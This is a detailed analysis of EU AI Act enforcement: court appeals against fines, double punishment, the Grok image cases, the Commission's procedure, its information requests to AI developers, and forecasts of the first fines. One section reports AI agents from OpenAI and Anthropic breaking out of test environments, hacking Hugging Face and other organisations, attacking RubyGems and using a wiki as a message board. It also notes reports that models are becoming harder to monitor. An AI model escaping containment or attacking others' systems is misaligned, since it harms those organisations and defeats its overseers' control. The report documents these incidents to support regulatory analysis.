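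The Administrative Court could not assess fault itself, because Amazon would then have lost the chance to have negligence examined at first instance. It sent the case back to the CNPD, which must assess negligence for each confirmed infringement and then choose a suitable measure. The outcome could be a larger fine, a smaller one or none. Commenting on the judgment, the CNPD (2026) stressed that the court had upheld its main findings and that Amazon now complied with the law. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) still described the case as back with the regulator in May 2026.

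In December 2025, France's highest administrative court reduced another Amazon fine, for monitoring warehouse staff, from €32 million to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746m GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026). The court found some of the monitoring lawful but upheld the findings that Amazon had kept data too long.

The Commission is unlikely to overlook fault when it fines the developer of a general-purpose model, because Article 101 of the AI Act expressly requires fault. National authorities are more likely to overlook it, because Article 99 does not expressly require fault. Article 99 also lets countries provide for warnings and non-monetary measures, so a company could use both of Amazon's arguments against a national authority that treats a fine as automatic.

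### Apple, Meta and X

Apple and Meta have challenged the €500 million and €200 million fines they received in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act. X and its parent X.AI Holdings went to court in February 2026 over the €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. None of these cases appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026.

In two competition cases, the General Court ruled about two years after the Commission's second Intel decision and five and a half years after its AdSense decision. With similar waits, the first judgments would come roughly between mid-2027 and late 2030 for Apple and Meta, and between early 2028 and mid-2031 for X. The new cases may go faster because they involve less economic evidence, but an appeal to the Court of Justice would add a year or more.

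The X judgment will also be relevant to whose turnover counts under Article 101 of the AI Act, and the Commission may have to issue its first fines under the Act before that is settled.

### When companies pay

Going to court does not by itself suspend a Commission fine. The company can pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee covering the fine and interest. If it pays and later wins, the Commission must return the money with interest. A company that gives a guarantee and loses owes interest for the whole period, on top of the bank's fees, so it gains little by delaying.

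National rules can be much more lenient on companies that appeal. Amazon paid nothing during its appeals because the CNPD's decision was suspended. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission needs a court to confirm a fine before it can collect, and an appeal delays that confirmation. According to press reports in early 2026, the Irish regulator had announced a little over €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%.

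Despite this tiny share, the companies may still pay. A handful of recent fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn account for nearly all of the €4 billion, and most were still in court. WhatsApp's €225 million fine dates from 2021, but the Court of Justice only ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in it. If no interest builds up on a fine, paying five years late reduces its real cost by 22% for a company that could earn 5% a year on the money.

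Fines are hardest to collect when a company has no assets in the EU. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photos, received fines totalling about €90 million from the French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities between 2022 and 2024. It has no office in the EU, disputes that the GDPR applies to it, and does not appear to have paid. Authorities can enforce fines against bank accounts and property within the EU, but American courts generally do not collect penalties for foreign governments.

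The AI Act requires model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This gives the AI Office a contact, but the provider may have no assets in the EU to seize if it doesn't pay a fine. That hardly matters for Google, Microsoft or Meta, which have large European subsidiaries and customers. A fine would be harder to collect from a small foreign developer that offers its model for free download. The Commission could restrict the model's sale in the EU, but copies already downloaded would remain in use.

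### One act, several fines

A company that has already paid one fine may object to a second for the same conduct. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Large regulatory fines usually count as criminal penalties for this purpose, even when no criminal court is involved.

The leading case is *bpost* (C-117/20), which the Court of Justice decided in March 2022. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company, bpost, €2.3 million over its discount system. A court annulled that fine because the discounts did not break the postal rules. Meanwhile, Belgium's competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its dominance through the same discounts.

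The protection applies if there is a final decision and a second proceeding against the same offender concerns the same facts. The facts must be identical, not merely similar, but it does not matter that the two laws describe the offence differently. Even then, the Court allows a second penalty under these conditions:

- The two laws pursue different legitimate aims.
- Clear rules let companies foresee that both could apply.
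- The authorities coordinate, and their proceedings are close together in time.
- The penalties taken together are proportionate to the seriousness of the conduct.

These conditions leave regulators a lot of room, but they can lose a fine if they don't coordinate. Volkswagen received a €5 million fine in Italy in 2016 and a €1 billion fine in Germany in 2018, both over its software for cheating emissions tests. The German fine became final first because Volkswagen accepted it. In 2023 the Court held that Italy could not maintain its fine if the facts were the same, since the two countries had not coordinated. A company could try to use this rule to block a large fine in one country by quickly accepting a small one in another.

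Article 99 already calls for authorities to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, and Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus on AI repeats this. A recital cannot create a binding duty on its own, so Recital 32 mainly supports the requirement that total fines be proportionate.

### Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot built into X, gives a real example of overlapping laws. Around the start of 2026, users had it alter photos of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Several authorities opened proceedings within weeks:

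| Law | Authority and date | Main question | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission, January 2026 | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | 6% of turnover |
| GDPR | Irish Data Protection Commission, February 2026 | Did X process people's data lawfully? | 4% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, January 2026 | Did X protect UK users from illegal content? | 10% of qualifying revenue |
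| UK data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office, February 2026 | Did X and xAI process people's data lawfully? | 4% of turnover |

Prosecutors in Paris are also investigating. The EU Charter does not stop British authorities from imposing their own fines.

The AI Act's ban on such systems applies only from 2 December 2026, after these images were made. If Grok still makes such images after that date, the AI Office could fine its provider up to 7% of turnover. The three EU ceilings would then add up to 17% of turnover, although the total fine would have to be proportionate.

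The ban may also not cover many of Grok's pictures, which showed adults in bikinis. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus, the ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, made without consent, of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in sexually explicit activities. X could still be liable for the bikini pictures under the other laws.

A company could challenge a second EU fine as double punishment. The authorities would probably reply that the facts differ, because failing to assess a risk before launch is not the same act as processing someone's photo or selling a system without safeguards. That argument is plausible, but less so if each decision relies mainly on the same images and the same missing filter. If the facts are identical, the authorities would have to meet the *bpost* conditions. The laws have different aims, so the outcome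 would depend largely on how well the Commission and the Irish regulator coordinate.

The offender must also be the same. The Irish inquiry concerns X's Irish company, while an AI Act fine would more likely go to xAI, which develops Grok. Normally these would count as two legal persons, each of which can be fined. But the Commission has argued in the X case that the companies and Musk form one economic unit. If the Commission uses that argument to count the group's turnover, the group will have a stronger claim that the same offender has already been punished.

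## What must happen before an AI Act fine, and how far has enforcement got?

The Commission had announced no fines, preliminary findings or formal proceedings under the AI Act by 6 December 2026, four months after it gained the power to fine model providers. It had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face formal proceedings over incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems.

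*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure for fining model providers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the fining power began. It does not cover the AI Office's newer power over AI systems. The Commission was still consulting on rules for that power in October.

### From information request to decision

| Stage | What the Commission does | What the provider can do |
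| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | Asks for documents and answers | Reply, or ask for more time |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Tests the model or appoints experts to test it | Object to an expert who is not independent |
| Opening of proceedings | Starts a case that may end in a fine | Offer commitments |
| Preliminary findings | Sets out the suspected infringements | See the evidence and reply in writing |
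| Decision | Fines the provider or closes the case | Challenge a fine in the General Court |

The Commission can send requests and evaluate models before it opens proceedings, so a company may be under investigation for a long time without a formal case against it.

To evaluate a model, the Commission must issue a decision stating what access it wants and by when. This can include access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for more access than the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot track what the evaluators do.

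Outside experts can do the testing. When the Commission checks their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since the few organisations that test the most advanced models often work under contract with the developers.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A provider would probably challenge such an order. The regulation that creates this power rests on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and a court might doubt that they allow it to create a power to block models.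 The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only uses that power earlier.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The permitted 4,700 characters a page allow roughly 40,000 words in total, and supporting evidence does not count towards the limit. The deadline will therefore probably be harder to meet than the page limit. A provider that wants more time has to ask, with reasons, before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

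The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named by the provider can read nearly all of the file unredacted, but they may not tell the provider what they read. Neither they nor the provider can see internal papers of the Commission, its scientific advisers or national authorities. Providers will probably challenge these restrictions on appeal, as Qualcomm did with the Commission's incomplete records.

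### Commitments and closure

A case can end without a fine. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it orders changes under Article 93. The provider can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding instead of issuing an order.

If the Commission opens proceedings and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision. If the case started with a complaint from a company that builds products on someone else's model, that company can comment before the Commission closes the case.

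Closing a case gives the provider only limited security. The European Commission can reopen it if the provider breaks its commitments, if the agreed measures do not work, if the decision to close the case relied on wrong information, or if the large-scale risks from the model change significantly. The last ground is broad because developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them.

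### The five-year and ten-year limits

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it stops. Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five years. The regulation's examples are requests for information or for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The period ends after ten years at the latest, however often it restarts.

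Suppose a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 September 2026. If the Commission does nothing, it loses the power to fine on 1 September 2031. If the Commission sends a further request on 1 March 2030, the five years start again and run until 1 March 2035. Opening proceedings on 1 March 2033 would restart them again, until 1 March 2038, but the ten-year limit ends the Commission's power to fine on 1 September 2036.

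Time a decision spends before the EU courts does not count towards either limit. The Commission could therefore lose in court and impose a replacement fine much later, as it did with Intel 14 years after the original fine.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. The term comes from competition law, where a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission asks by formal decision, as it could have done for X's turnover, the company must answer or risk a fine, but it can challenge the decision in court.

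On paper, the AI Act is stricter than competition law. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information requested, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without mentioning a formal decision. In practice, the Commission seems to be following the gentler sequence used in competition cases. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can issue a new one, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

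This may also explain why press accounts differ. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a news agency report, describes the requests as binding. That is a correct reading of Article 91, even though the title of the requests suggests otherwise.

A company is therefore unlikely to be fined only for ignoring one request from the Commission. Giving a misleading answer is riskier, because the Commission can open a case over it without sending a second request.

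### What the AI Office has done since August

Accounts of when the first requests went out differ by about a week. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August 2026. That Wednesday, Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date. The later date, 1 September, is when the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

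The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Separately, it asked some leading developers about security: how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

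Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, and said the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October, she confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed several incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

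That same day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. More questions followed in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions one about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

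The Commission's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked the companies about every time a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. A company that leaves out an incident can be fined for an incomplete answer, but a full list may supply the evidence for a larger case.

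On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The "first enforcement actions" mentioned on the Commission's page about the November panel meeting are therefore most likely these requests.

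The AI Office has also prepared for cases that start with a tip. The European Commission announced a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a secure tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, because an escape that stays inside a developer's own network may leave no trace outsiders can find.

### Does the Act cover escapes during testing?

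Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported the requests, raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping.

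A Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the exemption, which depends on whether a model is on the market, not on what it does to others. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may stem from the models' "development" as well as from their sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

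The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to models on the market, so it never covered a model still in testing. The strength of that reply would depend on which models escaped and whether the companies released them before or after the escape, if at all.

Timing is another problem for the Commission. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic disclosed its three before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 began to apply. The duties already applied to new models, but the companies could argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued afterwards, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

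Late reporting could be easier to prove. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the Graz incident, but Regnier declined to say when. According to an article in The Next Web that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

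Given these doubts, binding commitments are a plausible outcome. The companies would avoid a fine, and the Commission could get safer test environments without waiting years for a court ruling. But commitments would leave unresolved whether the Act covers future escapes.

### National authorities

Many countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026, only eight had a contact point on the European Commission's list. In late July, days before enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding governments that effective enforcement depended on their designating authorities properly and giving those authorities enough resources.

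A country must pass penalty rules as well as name an authority. Italy's AI law took effect in October 2025 and made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority. But it left the authorities' inspection and sanctioning powers to later decrees, which the government had a year to write.

Ireland divided supervision among existing regulators, with a new national AI Office to coordinate them. That office was due to be set up by August 2026, according to Foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Ireland's data protection authority has led many of the largest GDPR cases, but Irish regulators will matter less under the AI Act because the Commission's AI Office supervises the largest developers' own chatbots.

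It is difficult to tell how many national cases are under way, because governments report their fines to the Commission only once a year and a small fine in one country could go unnoticed elsewhere. According to Uuk, member states discussed their experience of market surveillance and banned practices on 18 November at the AI Board, where national representatives meet. National authorities have fairly little to enforce, since most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

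### Staff and political pressure

The AI Office is small for its task. In June 2026, Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that it had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that in late July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are additions to the Office's staff, the total is about 180.

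Only some of these people work on investigations, because the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and now supervises AI systems as well as models. A few dozen specialists may be enough for one or two serious cases, but hardly for 30 at once. The office is therefore more likely to pursue infringements that are visible from outside, such as a missing summary of training data, and incidents that the company has already admitted.

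The Commission has also been patient with companies that cooperate. When it published the code of practice in 2025, it promised to work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented it rather than treat them as in breach, and to enforce the rules fully from August 2026. Mätzler describes its approach before then as very cooperative. The August requests continued this pattern to some extent, since they went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report cited by Cornelißen.

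But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code and were in close contact with the Commission, and they are now the most likely targets of the first formal proceedings. Cooperation seems to delay proceedings but not to prevent them after a serious incident.

The US government has opposed European fines on American technology companies. McNeil writes that recent antitrust fines had annoyed President Trump. In September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. That December, the US government banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

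These threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google another €890 million in July 2026. They may have delayed some decisions or reduced some fines, but this is hard for outsiders to establish.

American pressure may be weaker in the cases over AI agents. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The US government would find it awkward to call a European investigation an attack on American companies while its own regulator is asking them about similar incidents.

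The US midterm elections in November could make the Commission more or less willing to impose fines. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article, the EU hoped Trump's losses would make a global agreement on AI more likely. The Commission would have somewhat less reason to fear retaliation from a weaker president, but if it wants an agreement, it may also prefer not to start a dispute over fines while it negotiates.

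Campaigners and researchers are the main groups pressing for faster action. In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations working on AI policy and safety asked the Commission to follow up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about themselves, such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on these reports.

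Two of the Parliament's 720 members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the letter. The incidents have probably done more than the letter to change the Commission's approach. Regnier was already talking about recalls on 11 September, the day the RubyGems attack became public.

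## What do forecasters expect, and how well founded are their forecasts?

Public forecasts about AI Act enforcement are scarce, and most had few participants. The main ones cover related events, such as an investigation or a fine under another law, rather than AI Act fines. Lawyers, officials and researchers have also made predictions, usually without probabilities.

### What the forecasting sites cover

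The questions come from two websites. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the market price serves as a probability. On Metaculus, people and sometimes bots submit forecasts, which the site combines.

On Manifold, *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* covers action against a leading AI developer in 2026, and *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider* covers a fine above $100 million for privacy violations by AI agents. On Metaculus, *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm. Another Metaculus question covers the largest GDPR fine before 2031.

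| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal AI Act enforcement action against a leading developer in 2026 | 63% | May 2026 | 11 | Conditions apparently met by October 2026 |
| Fine above $100 million by a G7 data authority over AI agents in 2026 | 26% | May 2026 | 1 | Open until 31 December 2026 |
| Commission designates a systemic-risk model by the end of 2025 | 35% | November 2025 | 85, including bots | No designation known |
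| Largest GDPR fine before 2031 | €2.62 billion | Late 2025 | 5 | Open |

These forecasts are not well founded. The 26% is one trader's opinion at best. The 35% combines far more forecasts, but the question was open for only a day, and Metaculus weighted all forecasters equally, whatever their record. A designation would also have been weak evidence about fines, because a model can fall under the stricter duties without one.

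### How the wording drives the numbers

Manifold's 63% mostly reflected the chance that the AI Office would send a formal information request in its first five months and announce it, rather than an expectation of tough enforcement. Under the question's rules, a regulator only had to announce one of several steps against a developer of the most advanced models: a formal investigation, a formal request for information, a notice of non-compliance, a fine, or a binding order to change or withdraw a system. An information request is the mildest of these and normally comes first.

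The AI Office sent such letters in August, and according to Mätzler they included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not identify the recipients, so traders could at first have argued over whether this was a public announcement. The confirmation in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients should resolve the question as yes. If the question had required a fine, a fair price in early December would be close to zero.

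Enforcement actions also far outnumbered fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions between May and autumn 2025, most of them to protect minors. The Commission had not yet imposed any DSA fines.

The question about AI agents has a different problem because it counts only fines from authorities in G7 countries. Even a record Irish fine on an AI developer would not make the answer yes. Ireland and Luxembourg, which are outside the G7, imposed the Meta and Amazon fines that the question's description gives as precedents.

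The law a question names matters just as much. *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025) drew 85 forecasters. The Commission fined X that quarter, but under the Digital Services Act, so the correct answer was no.

Of these forecasts, only the one for the largest GDPR fine predicts an amount. The prediction is €2.62 billion, more than double the current record, but it covers every industry and several years, so it is closer to a forecast of an extreme fine than of a typical one. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine that large would be lawful only for a provider with a turnover of at least €87 billion, far more than OpenAI had in 2025.

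### A base rate from three earlier laws

Without a direct forecast, the best starting point is a base rate, meaning how long similar laws took to produce a first major fine. The table counts from the date when the duties began to apply to the companies concerned:

| Law | Duties applied | First major fine | Wait | Same wait from 2 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, by the French authority (January 2019) | 8 months | April 2027 |
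| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million (April 2025) | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | X, €120 million (December 2025) | 27 months | November 2028 |

This points to a first major AI Act fine between April 2027 and November 2028. The average wait of 16 months gives December 2027.

The range looks more informative than it is. Suppose the AI Act is simply a fourth law of the same kind. Its wait is then equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, second longest or longest of the four. With n past cases, the probability of each position is:

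1 / (n + 1) = 1 / 4 = 25%

Even if the comparison is perfect, the range from April 2027 to November 2028 covers only half of the probability. There is a 25% chance of a fine before that period and a 25% chance that the first fine comes later or never.

The comparison is rough, and its dates depend heavily on what counts as a "major" fine, which has no agreed definition. If "major" means at least €100 million, the GDPR's first major fine is Amazon's in July 2021, after 38 months. A court has since annulled that fine. This definition makes the GDPR the slowest of the three laws instead of the fastest, and moves the end of the range from November 2028 to October 2029.

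The starting date is also debatable. Counting from August 2025, when the duties for new general-purpose models began, the two shortest waits would have ended in April and September 2026, and both dates passed without a fine. August 2026 is the better start because providers of these models could not be fined before then, although the AI Office had already spent a year collecting information.

The sample also excludes laws that have never led to a major fine, which biases it towards laws that produced one quickly. A law can go a long time without one. The first duties on illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act became enforceable in March 2025, and almost a year later Ofcom's largest fine for missing age checks was £1.35 million.

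The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment start later, in December 2027, so the same three waits give dates from August 2028 to March 2030. The duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 start in August 2027, which gives dates from April 2028 to November 2029.

### From opening a case to a fine

Forecasters can also estimate the date by counting from the opening of formal proceedings, since the Commission has to open a case before it can fine anyone. This is probably the better method now that the first cases seem close.

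| Company and law | Proceedings opened | Fine | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple and Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months |
| X, DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months |
| Google, DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months |
| AliExpress, DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months |

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, as Bloomberg reported it might, these times imply a first fine between January 2028 and May 2029, noticeably later than the first estimate. The early end of that range may be too optimistic, because the fastest cases were under the DMA, which tells the Commission to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening proceedings.

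The AI Act's five-year and ten-year limits put much less pressure on the Commission. The draft rules for AI systems would be no stricter because, as Rijo explains, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period.

A fine for obstructing an investigation could come much sooner. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that such a fine needs no other infringement, and a wrong answer can be simple to prove. In 2017, five months after sending formal objections, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under merger law for misleading it about the purchase of WhatsApp. A similar case under the AI Act could lead to a fine in 2027, but this is not the most likely outcome, because large developers have lawyers to check their answers.

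Two other things could speed up an ordinary case. OpenAI and Anthropic have already admitted the break-ins by their agents, so the Commission has fewer facts to prove. The Commission also decides alone, whereas GDPR authorities often have to agree on a decision with each other.

On the other side, the legal arguments are new, especially the one about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Enforcement is also understaffed. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, puts the number of people working on enforcement at about 35 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The 38 extra posts that the Commission announced in July still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

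### Whether there will be a fine

Named experts have mostly been careful in their forecasts. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), lawyers at Wilson Sonsini find it "difficult to predict" how the AI Office will use its powers. They mention that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights want strong enforcement, but that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", its informal talks with developers.

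The AI Office openly prefers dialogue to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says they will continue or even intensify after August 2026. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Touzet and the other signatories of a letter to the Commission wanted it to use its powers early. They argued that the system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases, and Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. This is partly a prediction, but it is weak evidence of what the Commission will do because it is mainly an argument for what the Commission should do.

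Forecasters are more pessimistic about national authorities. Guido Scorza, then a member of Italy's data protection authority, said at a 2024 conference that national penalties would probably take some time because authorities would wait for guidance from the Commission, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. His forecast has held up well, as the Commission still has not published a method for calculating fines. In May 2025 Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said that a shortage of money and experts was hampering enforcement and that "most member states are almost broke," according to Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025).

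These pessimists do not really contradict the traders on Manifold, who could win their bets without any national authority acting. Christoph pointed out in May 2026 that the Commission opened DSA cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. This does not contradict the traders either, because investigations can start quickly even if fines come slowly. The *Artificial Intelligence Annual Guide 2025* (2025), from the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, correctly predicted that the AI Office would begin to use its powers in 2026, but that prediction was not a forecast of a fine either.

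Forecasters disagree mainly about how long the Commission will accept promises from a company before penalising it. Those who expect binding commitments in the cases over AI agents should expect the first major fine well after 2028, or against a company outside those cases. Those who think the Commission will fine OpenAI or Anthropic to deter others should expect it around 2028. The outcome of the first formal case will be better evidence on this than any existing forecast.

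### Who will be fined, and how much

In October 2025 Luca Bertuzzi, then a journalist at the news service MLex, named OpenAI, xAI and Mistral as developers that could be exposed. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, a Dutch privacy authority's study of election advice from chatbots appeared to reveal early breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. A year later, his Euronews article on the escaped agents concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these two, the earlier article had named only OpenAI, and for a different reason, which suggests that new incidents can quickly make a list of likely targets out of date.

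Predictions about which issues the AI Office would raise first have been somewhat more accurate. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 31 July 2026) reported that the office was expected to begin with priority issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. The August requests did cover security, but more companies received questions about copyright.

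The first company fined may therefore not be a famous one. A small developer that ignores the Commission and never publishes its training summary would be an easy case. But if its turnover is below €500 million, the fine could not exceed €15 million, which few people would call major. Forecasts should separate the first fine from the first large one, since they could be years apart and involve quite different companies.

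How large a fine is likely to be depends heavily on who receives it. Past DMA and DSA fines came to between about 1.4% and 7% of the ceiling, or between about 0.14% and 0.43% of group turnover in the cases of Apple and AliExpress. Applying both measures to two developers gives very different amounts:

| | OpenAI, on 2025 revenue of $13 billion | Alphabet, on turnover of €300 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
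| Ceiling under Article 101 | $390 million | €9 billion |
| Same share of the ceiling | $5 million to $27 million | €126 million to €630 million |
| Same share of turnover | $18 million to $56 million | €420 million to €1.3 billion |

These are comparisons rather than predictions, and OpenAI's figures will be higher if the Commission uses a later year's revenue. Based on past practice, a fine of hundreds of millions is much more plausible for Alphabet than for OpenAI, even though OpenAI currently looks more likely to face a case. Forecasts that assume the most likely target will receive the largest possible fine will probably be wrong.

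*What the first EU AI Act fine will probably look like*, a blog post by the company Velatir, contains one of the few explicit guesses at an amount. It describes a hypothetical €15 million fine on a mid-sized technology company in 2027. The date is possible, if a little early. The amount is harder to believe, because for many mid-sized companies €15 million would be the maximum fine for anything except a banned practice.

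### Reports of fines that never happened

Velatir's post describes its imagined fine in the past tense, so a hurried reader or a search tool could mistake it for news. Other websites have reported AI Act fines as fact.

The most detailed false report is *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), published by Praesum.ai, a website that offers companies help with AI governance. It describes three fines that the Commission supposedly imposed on 14 February 2026, totalling €18.4 million: €7.2 million on a German insurer, €6.8 million on a Dutch maker of recruitment software and €4.4 million on a Belgian public body. The article doesn't name the three organisations, all of which had supposedly failed to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

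This story cannot be true, because under the timetable reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission could not fine anyone under Article 101 until August 2026. That article also covers only model providers, not insurers or public bodies, and the high-risk duties that the three had supposedly breached were not in force either.

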